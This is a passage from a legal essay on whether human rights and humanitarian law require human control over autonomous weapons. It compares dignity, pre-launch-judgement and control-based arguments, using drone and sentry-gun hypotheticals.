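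"Human Rights Law and Human Control of Autonomous Weapons in Armed Conflict" argues that a new treaty rule would be better but may never come, so it turns to human rights law. The right to life, as the Committee reads it, includes a life with dignity, and dignity includes personal autonomy. Humanitarian law neither supports nor rejects human control, so the two bodies of law do not conflict. Human rights law can be the *lex specialis* because it alone addresses the question, as some scholars already argue for privacy and data protection in war. Humanitarian law would still determine whom the army may kill, but human rights law would require a human to make the final decision.

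The argument is weakest in its claim that humanitarian law is silent. Humanitarian law has few rules on data protection but many on killing in combat, and one can read the absence of a rule on who decides to kill as leaving that choice to armies. In the 1996 opinion that lawyers cite for the *lex specialis* principle, the International Court of Justice also said that no rule makes the legality of using a weapon depend on specific authorisation.

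Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that lawyers have almost never applied human rights law to targeting decisions in active hostilities, and that states may not accept the argument. They also call the existence of the human rights duty uncertain, because paragraph 65 left the difficult questions unanswered.

The duty they propose would require an operator who can intervene while the weapon is engaging a target. Judgement exercised only in the design or at launch would not count. Yet they say that their approach depends on the formal ability to choose, however strong the pressures on the person choosing. They conclude that soldiers keep their agency even if they habitually defer to the recommendations of targeting software. On this account, even the operator of what Boulanin and colleagues call an autonomous weapon in disguise has the choice that dignity requires. This makes the duty easier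 for armies to meet but less valuable to the person targeted.

### Freedom of thought and conflicts between values

Saxon's doctoral dissertation at Leiden University, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (2016), focuses less on the target than on the people who would otherwise have to decide whether to kill. Its sixth chapter covers human rights law. Besides the right to life, Saxon relies on freedom of thought and freedom of expression.

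Deciding whether to kill someone or try to capture them requires weighing conflicting values, and people learn to do this by doing it. Saxon argues that if armies and police forces give such decisions to software, their members lose the chance to work out their own moral and legal responsibilities, and society slowly loses the skill. Saxon regards this as a restriction on freedom of thought, which states may not suspend even in an emergency. Saxon's claim about freedom of expression is weaker, since Saxon accepts that national security can justify the limits these weapons place on it.

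Saxon would let machines follow "mechanical" rules, as an autopilot does when it holds an aircraft's altitude, but would leave complex decisions between conflicting values to humans. The chapter recommends a "co-active" design, in which human and machine work as a team.

This argument interprets freedom of thought very broadly. The right mainly protects people from governments that dictate or punish beliefs, and Saxon concedes that fielding an autonomous weapon is not in itself a restriction of that kind. A soldier who no longer stands sentry because the gun does it can still form his own views about killing. Saxon cites no court ruling that losing practice at hard decisions violates the right. The worry that armies will forget how to make such decisions is reasonable, but it is a better argument for a policy on training and weapon design than for a legal claim.

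### Cruel soldiers, blind bombs and programmed mercy

Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer at the University of Copenhagen, argued that critics compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and never gives in to negative emotions (Heller 2023). He wrote that decades of psychological research show how badly bias, emotion and physical limits distort human decisions in combat. Shany and Shereshevsky quote his further point, from the same article, that anyone who counts the lives that compassion saves must also count the times when a soldier shows none and intentionally kills a civilian.

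In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, a reply to his critics, Heller (2025) argues that sparing lawful targets is more likely to dehumanise war than to humanise it, because doing so has unintended consequences and because compassion comes with biases and negative emotions. Two of those critics, Schwarz and Renic (2025), agree in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* that humanity is a constant disappointment in war, but suspect "that we will miss it when it is gone".

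Heller's objection is strongest against the version based on compassion. Shany and Shereshevsky can answer that the freedom to refuse has value even if soldiers seldom use it. But soldiers may spare some people more readily than others, because they do not see everyone as equally similar to themselves. Orwell held his fire because the running man was visibly a fellow creature, "similar to yourself".

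Bombs and missiles are a harder problem for the dignity argument, because their victims cannot appeal for mercy either. A bomber crew at high altitude would not see anything about the person below that might make them hold fire. Sharkey (2018) concludes that opponents of autonomous weapons should not rely on dignity alone, because the concept is ambiguous and other weapons are undignified too. Ethik und Militär's *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* adds that imprecise weapons have left many people to die slowly and in misery, so a precise autonomous weapon might even be preferable.

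Heyns could reply that with a bomb, a human at least decided on the particular attack. This reply is strong for a drone operator who has watched someone for an hour, but weak for gunners who shell a map square without knowing who is in it. If dignity requires somebody to consider the individual, much ordinary warfare violates it. If it requires only that a human ordered the attack, an officer who switches on an autonomous gun meets the requirement. Supporters need a position between these, such as requiring that a human could still have changed the outcome shortly before the shot.

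The concept of dignity itself also raises doubts. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) points out that violations of dignity would often be invisible in practice. It also reports that some may consider dignity a distinctly Western idea, and that China's submissions to the Geneva talks included essentially all the objections in an ICRC report except the dignity objection. The charge of Western bias is odd, because some of the argument's best legal support comes from the African Charter and the African Commission.

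Engineers might also program a weapon to hold its fire in some cases where the law allows it to shoot. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that this would weaken their argument from the structure of humanitarian law. They are less sure that it would answer the argument from choice, because the restraint would itself be programmed, and they see few signs that states plan to build such a weapon. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* (2022) proposes that a weapon meets the basic standard of respect if it acts as a responsible combatant would. Under this test, a weapon that let the half-dressed man run on would pass, even though its restraint was programmed.

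The disagreement is about whether dignity depends on what happens to the target or on who decides it. Shany and Shereshevsky sometimes write as if dignity depended on the outcome being open, but a gun that randomly spared one person in ten would leave everyone's fate open, and hardly anyone would call that respect. Heyns objects that autonomous weapons are partly unpredictable, while Shany and Shereshevsky object that the weapons make outcomes fixed. These objections are consistent only if the underlying fault is that no human makes the decision.

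### If the machine would save more civilians

Heller considers it ethically problematic to reject autonomous weapons even if they would kill fewer civilians. He would let a state use one only in kinds of combat where the state can show that the weapon complies with humanitarian law at least as well as human soldiers do. He expects weapons to meet this standard fairly soon in some air and naval combat, but perhaps never in close combat in crowded cities. He says his optimism is a prediction and could be wrong.

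Those who argue from dignity disagree on how to answer him. Heyns would forbid full autonomy even if it saved lives, just as human rights law forbids torture even when it might save them. He also cites a 2006 ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which struck down a law allowing the defence minister to have a hijacked airliner shot down. The judges based their decision partly on the dignity of the people on board.

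Neither comparison fits well. Treaties ban torture absolutely, but the ones Heyns relies on contain no such rule about human decisions to kill. The airline passengers were innocent, whereas the army is allowed to kill an enemy fighter anyway and only the method is in dispute. If keeping soldiers on the fence meant that more shepherds died, those shepherds would die for the sake of the dignity of fighters who would be killed in either case. Heyns replies that the choice is never so simple, because the machine will still make errors and it may be unclear who is accountable for them.

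Saxon accepts that an autonomous weapon might free civilians from an abusive armed group faster and more accurately than soldiers could, or might be better than sending troops with a record of abuses. But Saxon thinks the harm to freedom of thought will usually outweigh such gains. Shany and Shereshevsky concede the most, accepting that a dramatic improvement in performance could override their argument and that even the right to life can yield to other considerations. They ask states to make a strong case that better compliance would make up for the harm to humanity and dignity, preferably in the legal review of new weapons that Additional Protocol I requires.

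At the base, the useful comparison would be between the gun alone and the same gun with an operator who can stop it. If adding the operator causes no extra deaths, the army can respect the dignity claim without sacrificing anyone. Respecting dignity conflicts with saving lives only where supervision makes the results worse, for example because attacks come too fast or because the operator wrongly overrides a correct identification. Heller thinks this second problem is serious enough that humans should be out of the loop wherever the weapon can be trusted. We cannot work out from the idea of dignity how often either problem occurs, because that depends on how people and machines perform.

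## The argument that humanitarian law governs combat and lets people decide in advance

Some military lawyers think humanitarian law already determines how much human control an attack needs. In their view, it sets out what commanders may attack and what they must check first, but does not require anyone to be watching when the weapon fires. They therefore think an officer can make every legally required decision before launch, by choosing the type of target, the area, the duration and the level of certainty required for the weapon to fire.

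Human rights law gives this view some support. The Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* states that lethal force consistent with humanitarian law and other applicable international norms is "in general, not arbitrary" (paragraph 64, quoted on the law blog Opinio Juris in *The Human Rights Committee's General Comment No. 36*, 2019). Because the Covenant forbids only arbitrary killing, it would normally let an officer decide at launch if the combat rules do.

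However, the Human Rights Committee's phrase "in general" leaves room for exceptions, and its reference to other norms means that compliance with humanitarian law may not always be enough. The same paragraph calls the two bodies of law complementary. Yuval Shany, who was responsible for the draft, said during the Committee's discussion that a practice that broke the combat rules on precaution and proportionality would automatically be an arbitrary deprivation of life, but one that respected them would not necessarily comply with human rights law.

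Paragraph 64 therefore creates a presumption in the army's favour. Anyone arguing that human rights law requires a human decision when force is used needs a more specific basis, which Shany and Shereshevsky try to find in dignity.

### Making the judgement before launch

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, both then at the US Naval War College, set out the military lawyers' case in *Out of the Loop* (2013), a reply to a Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban. They argue that critics confuse weapons that are unlawful in themselves with unlawful uses of lawful weapons. A weapon is unlawful in itself if nobody can aim it at a lawful target or control its effects, as with a contagious disease. A weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians can still be lawful if an army means to use it only where there are no civilians, for example against tanks in a remote desert. A person who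 sent the same weapon to a road with mixed military and civilian traffic would be breaking the law.

Schmitt and Thurnher accept that machines will not be able to make the law's more subjective judgements for the foreseeable future. One of these is proportionality, which depends on circumstances. For example, destroying a command post is worth more early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat. But they argue that people still make these judgements, only earlier. Someone sets the limits beyond which the weapon will not attack, and a commander then decides whether a weapon with those limits is suitable for a particular place. If it is not, the commander must not launch it. They therefore say that humans are never really "out of the loop".

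The way courts judge commanders also supports this argument. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, Nathan Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, describes the "Rendulic rule", which comes from a war crimes trial after the Second World War. Under this rule, courts judge people on the information reasonably available to them when they planned, authorised or carried out an attack. Infantry clearing a trench can often see that an enemy is too badly wounded to fight. The pilot of a fast jet strafing the same trench usually cannot, and the law does not require the pilot to do so. Wood concludes that a weapon's poor view of the fighting limits where commanders may use it but does not make it illegal.

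Schmitt and Thurnher acknowledge that a decision made in advance to use an autonomous weapon generally becomes less reasonable the longer it has been since a person last programmed the weapon. With most autonomous weapons, nobody can change the settings after launch or after the communication link fails. If a commander relied on a study of when civilians usually move through an area, the civilians' habits may have changed since.

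This concession brings Schmitt and Thurnher closer to Lieblich and Benvenisti, who object to any commitment that attackers make before they know the circumstances. But Schmitt and Thurnher treat the delay as one factor in whether the launch was reasonable, so a short delay in a quiet area may not matter.

### Adjustable limits on doubt and civilian harm

Suppose an army expects enemy tanks to cross a block of farmland measuring five kilometres by five. At 06:00 an officer launches a drone with four missiles. It will search the area for six hours and fire at whatever its software identifies as a tank. Six hours is a realistic search time for this hypothetical drone. The Israeli Harpy NG, a loitering munition that attacks radars, can stay in the air for up to nine hours, according to a source quoted in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020).

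The officer's first problem is doubt about whether a target is civilian. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and has a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes. Schmitt and Thurnher read the law as forbidding an attack only when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate.

They suggest that software could use sensor readings to estimate the probability that a target is lawful. A child-sized figure would lower the probability, and a person firing a weapon would raise it. A person would set the minimum probability at which the autonomous weapon may fire, and might set it lower on an active battlefield than in a quiet area. The autonomous weapon could also wait for better evidence, even until the enemy shot at it, because it has no life to protect.

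To illustrate the officer's choice with invented numbers, suppose 10 tanks and 50 tractors and excavators cross the area during the six hours. At one setting, the software recognises 90% of the tanks and mistakes 2% of the other vehicles for tanks. On average, it would identify nine real tanks and one civilian vehicle as tanks, so 90% of its identifications would be correct. A stricter setting might find only seven of the tanks but mistake just 0.5% of the other vehicles, making about 97% of the identifications correct. With the stricter setting, the officer would miss more tanks but kill fewer farmers.

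These percentages depend on the traffic as well as the software. If only one tank comes instead of ten, the first setting still produces one mistaken identification, but on average only 0.9 correct ones. More than half of the "tanks" would then be civilian vehicles, even though the drone had not changed. An officer who relied on the nine-in-ten figure at 06:00 could be badly wrong by 08:00. Halving the area or the search time does not necessarily help, since that may remove tanks and tractors in equal proportion. Such limits reduce the error rate only if the officer uses them to pick a place or an hour with few civilian vehicles.

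The second setting concerns bystanders. American forces already have a procedure for estimating civilian casualties, based on factors such as the weapon's precision, its blast and the buildings near the target. Schmitt and Thurnher think a weapon could perform a similar calculation. But the procedure does not measure military advantage, so somebody would have to decide beforehand how much civilian harm each type of target could justify. They suggest that accepting one civilian death for a tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. The law contains no such figure, and they stress that the test is whether the commander's judgement was reasonable.

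If nobody can adjust this limit, it has to be very conservative, and the commander must leave the drone on the ground on days when destroying a tank would not justify any civilian death. An adjustable limit is more useful because the officer could set it just before launch, or lower it by radio at 09:00 on hearing that displaced families were walking through the area.

Schmitt and Thurnher also expect weapons that adjust the limits themselves. A drone might raise the limit on civilian harm when it finds several tanks together, or when a tank is heading for the front. This weakens their claim that humans make the decision, because the officer would have approved a formula for weighing lives, perhaps without knowing what result it would produce at 11:00. In 2013, they wrote that nobody had yet developed algorithms for military advantage and that measuring doubt reliably would be very difficult.

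### Whether the law requires human judgement at all

Schmitt and Thurnher leave the legal judgement with people and change only its timing. Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, goes further. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take precautions, such as doing everything feasible to verify the target and choosing weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm. Jensen argues that these rules prescribe an analysis but do not require a human to carry it out, and that machines may one day do it as well as people or better. He quotes another scholar, Masahiro Kurosaki, who regards the law's focus on humans as "merely a product of the history" of the law.

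Jensen's other argument relies on what states have said at the Geneva talks. In *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)* (2020), he finds that they have not agreed whether a human must select and engage targets, and concludes that the law does not currently require it. This is a good argument against a new customary rule, which would need wide acceptance among states. It is less convincing about a treaty already in force, because disagreement among states about what Article 57 means would not prove that the more permissive reading is right.

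The wording of Article 57 also causes difficulty for Jensen because it places some duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which the ICRC takes to mean human beings. Wood agrees that the law binds combatants rather than their equipment. But a person who owes a duty can use a machine to carry out part of it, so the wording alone does not show how much of the analysis an officer may delegate.

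This argument reflects a disagreement about whether humanitarian law regulates only effects or also requires people to evaluate and judge. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) describe both approaches in a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Under the first, an army may combine humans and machines however it likes, provided the results are lawful. Under the second, lawful results are not enough. They found no general rule in humanitarian law on the type and degree of human involvement required, and they left open how far in advance people may make the evaluations the law demands.

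Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges critics who say that machines can never comply with the law because they lack human understanding. This supports those who judge the weapons by their effects, but it does not address the view that the law requires human judgement as well as the right result.

### When an attack begins and how many there are

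Most of the combat rules apply to "attacks", so whether a decision made in advance can satisfy them depends on what counts as an attack. Under Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, an attack is any act of violence "against the adversary", whether offensive or defensive. This definition does not settle whether a drone's attack begins at launch or when the drone finds a tank, or whether four missiles count as one attack or four.

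Wood argues that only people can attack, because only people can act. After launch, the weapon merely "executes processes", much as a shell follows the path the gunner set. The attack is therefore the officer's decision to deploy the weapon, and that one decision can cover everything the weapon does afterwards. Wood does not think this lets commanders deploy weapons however they like, and warns that a weapon without limits on time and place could endanger large areas.

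Wood tests his view with an enemy command centre in a city, where between five and ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, work alongside the soldiers. A precision-guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. The alternative is a small armed drone that recognises uniforms well and weapons less well. It would kill all the soldiers, but also three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that if the bomb would be lawful, the drone must be lawful too. The attacker would normally have to choose the drone, because Article 57 requires the less harmful means when feasible.

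Fewer deaths are hard to object to, but the proportionality rule covers incidental deaths, not shots aimed at civilians. The bomb kills the cleaner because he is in the building, while the drone identifies him as a target and shoots him. Wood answers that the officer is attacking the command centre in both cases and that nobody else is making a decision. His answer works if the whole operation is one attack on the building. If each shot is an attack, the officer has launched several attacks knowing that some will be aimed at civilians, and it is much less clear that the low death toll makes them lawful.

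The ICRC takes this second view of the shots. It treats every strike as a separate attack that begins when someone activates the weapon. One practical reason is that humans must make the legal assessments, and with an autonomous weapon they can be sure of making them only before they switch it on. Another is that the 1996 treaty rules on mines apply several precautions from the moment somebody lays a mine. Brehm describes a narrower reading, from the drafting of Additional Protocol I, under which each attack would start only when a mine, or in this example the drone, directly endangered someone.

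For the officer with the drone, these readings have different consequences.

| How to count the attack | What the officer must decide at 06:00 | What must happen when the drone finds a tank |
|---|---|---|
| One attack, which begins at launch | Whether the operation as a whole is lawful | No new assessment merely because the drone has found a target |
| One attack for each strike, all beginning at launch | Whether every strike that might follow would be lawful | No separate approval, but the officer must already have allowed for this situation |
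| One attack for each strike, beginning when the drone endangers someone | Whether to start the search | Somebody must assess that strike before the missile leaves |

In a hypothetical operation, three tanks are in empty fields and the fourth has stopped beside a farmhouse with three people inside. The officer has decided that each tank justifies at most one civilian death. If the launch counts as one attack, the officer might add up the limits and judge the operation proportionate, since four tanks would justify four deaths and only three are likely. If each strike counts as a separate attack, the one beside the farmhouse is disproportionate, because it would kill three people for a single tank. Schmitt and Thurnher attach their limits to particular types of target, so a drone programmed as they suggest would also not fire on the fourth tank.

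Adding up the military advantage of several strikes has some legal basis. Several states, including Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, have declared that military advantage must be assessed for an attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts that strikes can belong together if, for example, they all serve to break up one air-defence system. The officer may then consider the wider operation when judging the value of each strike, but the operation must have definite limits, and unrelated strikes need separate assessments. Destroying the tank beside the farmhouse may be worth more than usual if the four tanks belong to a unit preparing one assault, but not if they just happen to pass through the same farmland that morning.

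The first two readings allow an officer to decide in advance. Only the third would require a decision when the drone uses force, which would make the drone almost a remote-controlled weapon. The case for deciding in advance therefore depends mainly on when the attack begins. The number of attacks determines how much the officer has to foresee.

### The Red Cross reading of the same rules

The ICRC's October 2025 paper does not analyze human rights law, law enforcement or ethics. It starts from the same combat rules as Schmitt and Thurnher and agrees with them that commanders, not weapons, must follow those rules, but it reaches much stricter conclusions.

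The ICRC says that lawfulness requires "context-specific human assessment and judgement", and doubts that numbers can replace this. In one example, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. If he is stealing them to sell, he keeps his protection from attack. If he is taking them to the enemy, he is directly participating in hostilities and soldiers may attack him while he does so. A sensor would record the same movements in both cases. Schmitt and Thurnher would answer that a human guard might not know his purpose either, and that the law may not require more of machines than of people.

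The ICRC wants the officer to judge every possible strike at launch, so the officer would have to allow for a reasonably foreseeable strike at 11:00 beside a market that opened at 10:00. Some weapons would fail this test however tightly the officer limited their use. The ICRC regards using a weapon as equivalent to firing blind if users cannot understand, predict and explain its effects, and it thinks this is likely with weapons whose machine learning changes how they behave during an attack.

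Wood disagrees. He accepts that probabilistic software makes a weapon less predictable, but argues that the weapon only has to be predictable enough for the particular mission. An army might accept a higher risk of error in an operation that a campaign depended on.

The two sides also draw different conclusions from the duty to take feasible precautions. Schmitt and Thurnher recognise that an autonomous weapon would be illegal if a human-controlled one could do the same job with less civilian harm and no significant extra risk. They expect the rule to favour the autonomous weapon in other cases, for instance where it has better sensors. The ICRC stresses that an army cannot use the speed of the weapon it chose as an excuse for omitting a precaution. If a slower weapon would have given someone time to prevent civilian deaths, the law may require it. This limits what commanders can gain from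 the Rendulic rule, because they are partly responsible for how little information they have when the weapon fires.

The ICRC wants a new treaty to make its conclusions definite rules. The treaty would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and allow the weapons only in places without civilians. It would also limit the area, the duration and the number of strikes. As far as feasible, a person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off. This requirement relates to the existing duty to cancel or suspend unlawful attacks. The drone over the farmland would not meet the condition about civilians, but a similar search over an empty training range might. The ICRC bases these proposals on existing law but admits that states disagree about what that law already requires. Its paper is therefore better evidence of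 how commanders can comply safely than of a settled legal duty to accept each limit.

Even these proposals would not require a person to approve each shot. The ICRC and the military lawyers agree that a decision at launch can be enough, but disagree about how many uncertain situations it may cover. They disagree most about weapons that target people, which the ICRC wants to ban because it can hardly imagine realistic combat in which they would not create a significant risk of violations.

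Surrender is an example. Wood points out that the law protects soldiers who "clearly" express an intention to surrender, and says that machines can reliably recognise someone who lays down a weapon and raises both hands. The ICRC replies that no single gesture has an agreed meaning. Some states treat a white flag as surrender, while others, including Canada and the United States, treat it only as a request to talk. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle may also look much like one about to fire it.

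In a civil war where fighters wear no uniform, Wood would have the weapon hold fire until a person clearly took part in the fighting, for example by aiming a gun at soldiers. Under that rule, the gun at the army base would often not fire on rebels who were acting as lookouts or directing mortar fire by telephone. The rule would protect the shepherd far better than one that targeted human shapes, but it would work only if the software could distinguish a man aiming a rifle from a man holding a stick, at night and 800 metres away.

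## The argument that the duty depends on control over the situation

Because soldiers in a civil war both fight and police, some lawyers conclude that neither the combat rules nor the law-enforcement rules can govern everything they do. In their view, which rules apply depends largely on control. The more an army controls a place or a person, the more it must act like a police force. An officer might therefore be free to set an autonomous gun's limits in advance during a battle but, a few hours later, once the army controls the area, have to decide on each shot.

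The combat rules let soldiers kill an enemy fighter partly because they usually have no other way to stop him. He is armed and has comrades nearby, so they cannot simply walk up and arrest him. When they can, killing him is much harder to justify.

### When an arrest is possible

Brehm summarises a test that Gloria Gaggioli and Robert Kolb proposed in a 2007 article. The combat rules apply as the *lex specialis* if the person is a lawful target, the state has too little control over that person to make an arrest, and the degree of violence is high. Otherwise the law-enforcement rules, which Brehm regards as the default, remain in force.

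Control here means practical control over the individual, regardless of who holds the territory. A patrol deep in rebel territory may be able to arrest a fighter if it has surrounded the hut he is in. An army that governs a province may still be unable to reach a sniper on a roof there.

This test has an awkward consequence for sentry guns, which cannot arrest anyone. An army that replaces ten guards with a gun makes arrests harder, and could then argue that it has a wider right to kill. The European Court's judgment in *Hamiyet Kaplan and Others v. Turkey* (2005) suggests a reply. Turkish forces had killed armed members of the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, in a raid that turned into a gunfight. Gaggioli explains that the Court faulted the preparations, partly because the forces had no non-lethal weapons and no training in non-lethal arrest. By the same reasoning, an army could not excuse a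 killing by saying that it had installed only a machine gun on the tower. But the Court applied law-enforcement rules, and Turkey did not accept that there was an armed conflict, so the case does not show what an army must prepare for when the combat rules apply.

At an ICRC meeting on occupied territory, two experts suggested a version of the test that a commander could use. If the troops do not expect other members of the armed group to intervene, they should treat the operation as law enforcement. If they expect a fight, they should plan under the combat rules. All but one of the other experts received the idea well, according to the record that Gaggioli quotes.

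### Military necessity and section IX

Nils Melzer, an international lawyer, reaches a similar result from humanitarian law alone. In *Targeted Killing in International Law* (2008), which Brehm cites, Melzer treats military necessity as a limit on force as well as a justification for it. An army may use only the force it needs in the circumstances, even if no specific rule forbids more. If soldiers can easily capture a fighter, they do not need to kill him.

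Melzer later wrote the ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009), which mainly explains when civilians lose their protection by joining the fighting. Section IX says that force against anyone an army may lawfully attack must not exceed "what is actually necessary to accomplish a legitimate military purpose". Under this rule, soldiers may still kill a lawful target unless it is clear that they could capture him, or otherwise put him out of the fight, without additional risk to themselves. According to the guidance, this limit is likely to matter most where troops pursue selected individuals in conditions that resemble peacetime policing.

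Gaggioli points out that this presumption still reverses the law-enforcement rules, which start from a duty to arrest. It is uncertain how much section IX would restrain a sentry gun. A loudspeaker can offer the rebel a chance to surrender, but someone must still go out to detain him, and a second rebel hiding nearby may attack them.

The Supreme Court of Israel imposed a stronger duty in its 2006 ruling on targeted killings, *The Public Committee against Torture in Israel v. The Government of Israel*. It applied the rules of combat to decide when civilians who take part in hostilities may lawfully be attacked. It then held that if the army can arrest, interrogate and try such a person, "those are the means which should be employed".

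This ruling gives the control view valuable support, but it comes from one national court and concerns civilians who join the fighting, not enemy soldiers. Its practical effect is also hard to measure. In 2010 the UN Human Rights Committee expressed concern that, despite the ruling, Israeli forces had targeted and killed 184 people in Gaza since 2003 and unintentionally killed 155 others. The count began three years before the ruling, so it does not show how many of the deaths came after it.

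### The military lawyers' objections

Section IX split the experts who had worked on the guidance. W. Hays Parks, an American military lawyer, withdrew his support, and Schmitt removed his name after seeing the final draft. *ICRC Guidance on Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2010) notes that the guidance is not legally binding and that the discussions behind it ended without consensus.

Sean Watts, a law professor at West Point, describes Parks's objections in the Lieber Institute's *Hays Parks and Direct Participation in Hostilities*. Parks argued that humanitarian law is the *lex specialis* on whom soldiers may attack and excludes rules from other bodies of law. In his view, being a combatant or taking a direct part in hostilities is enough to justify an attack on that person, and soldiers need not prove military necessity again. Earlier drafts of the guidance had apparently relied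 on Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, which requires an attack to offer "a definite military advantage". Parks replied that the article covers only objects, and the published guidance does not rely on it.

Parks, who also knew a great deal about ballistics and wounds, argued that even high-velocity bullets often fail to kill, so soldiers usually need overwhelming force to be sure of stopping an enemy and could die if they paused to consider using less. This objection is weaker for a sentry gun, which can't be killed, although a delay in firing during an assault could still get the soldiers behind it killed. Parks's legal objections, however, apply equally to people and machines.

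In 2013 the American law professor Ryan Goodman argued that humanitarian law itself sometimes forbids killing an enemy whom soldiers could capture. Schmitt replied that humanitarian law contains no general duty to capture. Both accepted that soldiers may not kill someone who is out of the fight, so their dispute concerns enemies who are at a disadvantage but have neither surrendered nor fallen into the army's hands.

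### The sleeping fighter

Experts at the ICRC's 2012 meeting tested the control view on a simple case. The army has located a rebel fighter who is asleep at home with his family, in an area that the government controls. A small majority of them thought that the combat rules applied, so soldiers could lawfully attack him in his bed, provided they took precautions and did not expect excessive harm to his family. Gaggioli reports that the majority argued that fighters are targets because of their status or function, and that requiring an imminent threat would treat them like civilians.

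The minority gave more weight to the other circumstances. The man was not fighting, no comrades were with him, and an arrest looked feasible. If he had been asleep in a rebel camp, they would have applied the combat rules.

Many participants doubted that control was a reliable test. Soldiers might control the house but not the village, and other fighters could then come to the man's rescue. One expert thought such factors were better suited to judges reviewing a killing afterwards than to soldiers with seconds to decide. Across the five cases they discussed, most participants relied mainly on the target's status, function or conduct. These were their personal opinions, and the ICRC did not set out its own position until 2015.

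The majority's position was less harsh in practice than it sounds, because most of those who favoured the combat rules thought a reasonable commander would probably order a capture anyway, to obtain intelligence and avoid turning local people against the army. Participants also broadly agreed that guards must escalate force gradually against captured fighters who riot or try to escape. One expert found this surprising, because most participants had just rejected applying police rules to fighters. The army's tight control over a prison may explain the change. But the law also treats captives as out of the fight, so the example does not show that control alone made the difference.

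The experts also agreed that when soldiers do not know who is approaching and the person seems to pose a threat, they should first use warnings and other milder measures where they can. Many derived this from the humanitarian-law duties to verify targets and to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Others relied on human rights law or on self-defence. On nearly every view, then, soldiers should warn the unidentified person 800 metres from the base, and the dispute over control mainly affects people whom the army has identified as fighters.

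Control would be even harder for a sentry gun to assess than status. Whether an arrest is possible depends on where the nearest patrol is, whether the track is mined and who else is hiding nearby. An officer may know all this, but would have to supply the information to the gun and keep it up to date.

### Guns that nobody switched on for combat

A killing can also fall outside the combat rules because it is unrelated to fighting the enemy. An act is part of the hostilities only if it has a "belligerent nexus", meaning that it is designed to support one party to the conflict by harming the other. A soldier who shoots a thief in the barracks kitchen has no such purpose, even during a war. The 2009 guidance says the same of guards who suppress a riot by captured soldiers or prevent their escape.

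Brehm applies this requirement to autonomous weapons. If the authorities switch on a gun to guard a power station, a prison or a border, nobody has decided to use it against the enemy party, so law-enforcement rules still govern its shots, even if a war is going on around it. If an officer activates the gun for combat, Brehm presumes that its later shots are part of the hostilities. The argument relies partly on an analogy with a cyber warfare manual, under which a device counts as a means of warfare only if the attacking party controls it.

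A gun at an army base is harder to classify, because it keeps out both rebels and trespassers. An officer could record its purpose as "defence against enemy attack" and then claim that the combat rules cover everything it does. Brehm considers control as well as purpose. Even if the gun was activated for combat, the combat rules may no longer apply once the army controls the situation well enough to use force in graduated steps.

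The reverse can happen at the power station. If rebels attack it, law-enforcement rules already let a guard use the gun against people who are about to kill the staff. But the guard may not shoot them as they run away merely because they are rebels. That would be allowed only under the combat rules, which on Brehm's reasoning apply only after a person decides to use the gun for combat.

### One gun from dawn to dusk

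Suppose that the base from the earlier examples also holds thirty captured rebels in a compound near its south fence. At 05:30 about forty rebels attack the north fence with rifles and mortars. They are lawful targets, nobody can arrest them and the violence is intense, so the combat rules apply under Gaggioli and Kolb's test. They also apply under a test based only on status. The duty officer allows the gun to fire at people within 600 metres of the north fence, and keeps watching. The ICRC would still object to letting an autonomous weapon target people, but on grounds other than the law-enforcement rules.

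At 06:15 the rebels start to withdraw. One is limping away, 300 metres from the fence, with no weapon in his hands. If his wounds prevent him from fighting, the army may not attack him under either set of rules. If he has only twisted an ankle, a lawyer who judges targets by status would probably still regard him as one. Gaggioli and Kolb would ask whether a patrol could capture him. This may be impossible while mortar shells are falling but feasible half an hour later, when the road is quiet.

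At noon, three hundred people fleeing a nearby village walk towards the same fence. The camera detects them two kilometres away. At four kilometres an hour, they will enter the gun's 600-metre zone in 21 minutes. If the morning's settings are still active then, the gun will have three hundred human shapes to target. Even the combat rules would forbid shooting them, because they are civilians. Under the law-enforcement rules, soldiers must also avoid using force on them as far as possible, for instance by instructing them over a loudspeaker and opening a safe route.

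Suppose two men in a crowd start firing rifles at soldiers while others throw stones. Experts at the 2012 meeting discussed a similar riot, and the vast majority would have applied combat rules and policing rules at the same time. Soldiers could attack the gunmen under the combat rules, provided they did not expect excessive harm to the people nearby, but would have to treat the stone-throwers as police would. Some experts doubted that soldiers could do this in practice. A gun that recognises only human shapes could not tell the two groups apart, so a person would have to aim it or switch it off.

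At dusk one of the captured rebels climbs out of the compound and runs for the south fence. The treaty rules for civil wars contain no equivalent of the Third Geneva Convention's duty to warn escaping prisoners, but the 2012 experts thought the guards should still escalate force gradually. Some thought he would become a target again as soon as he got out of the camp, others only when he rejoined his armed group or was about to. On a thermal camera he looks much like the men who attacked at dawn, though he is running in the opposite direction.

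Brehm concludes that the people using an autonomous weapon must be able to recognise in time when the combat rules no longer fit, and adapt the operation. Somebody at the base therefore has to follow events and have the authority and technical means to change the gun's settings. Under Brehm's two-level standard, that person would also have to move from supervising the gun at dawn to personally controlling each shot at noon and dusk.

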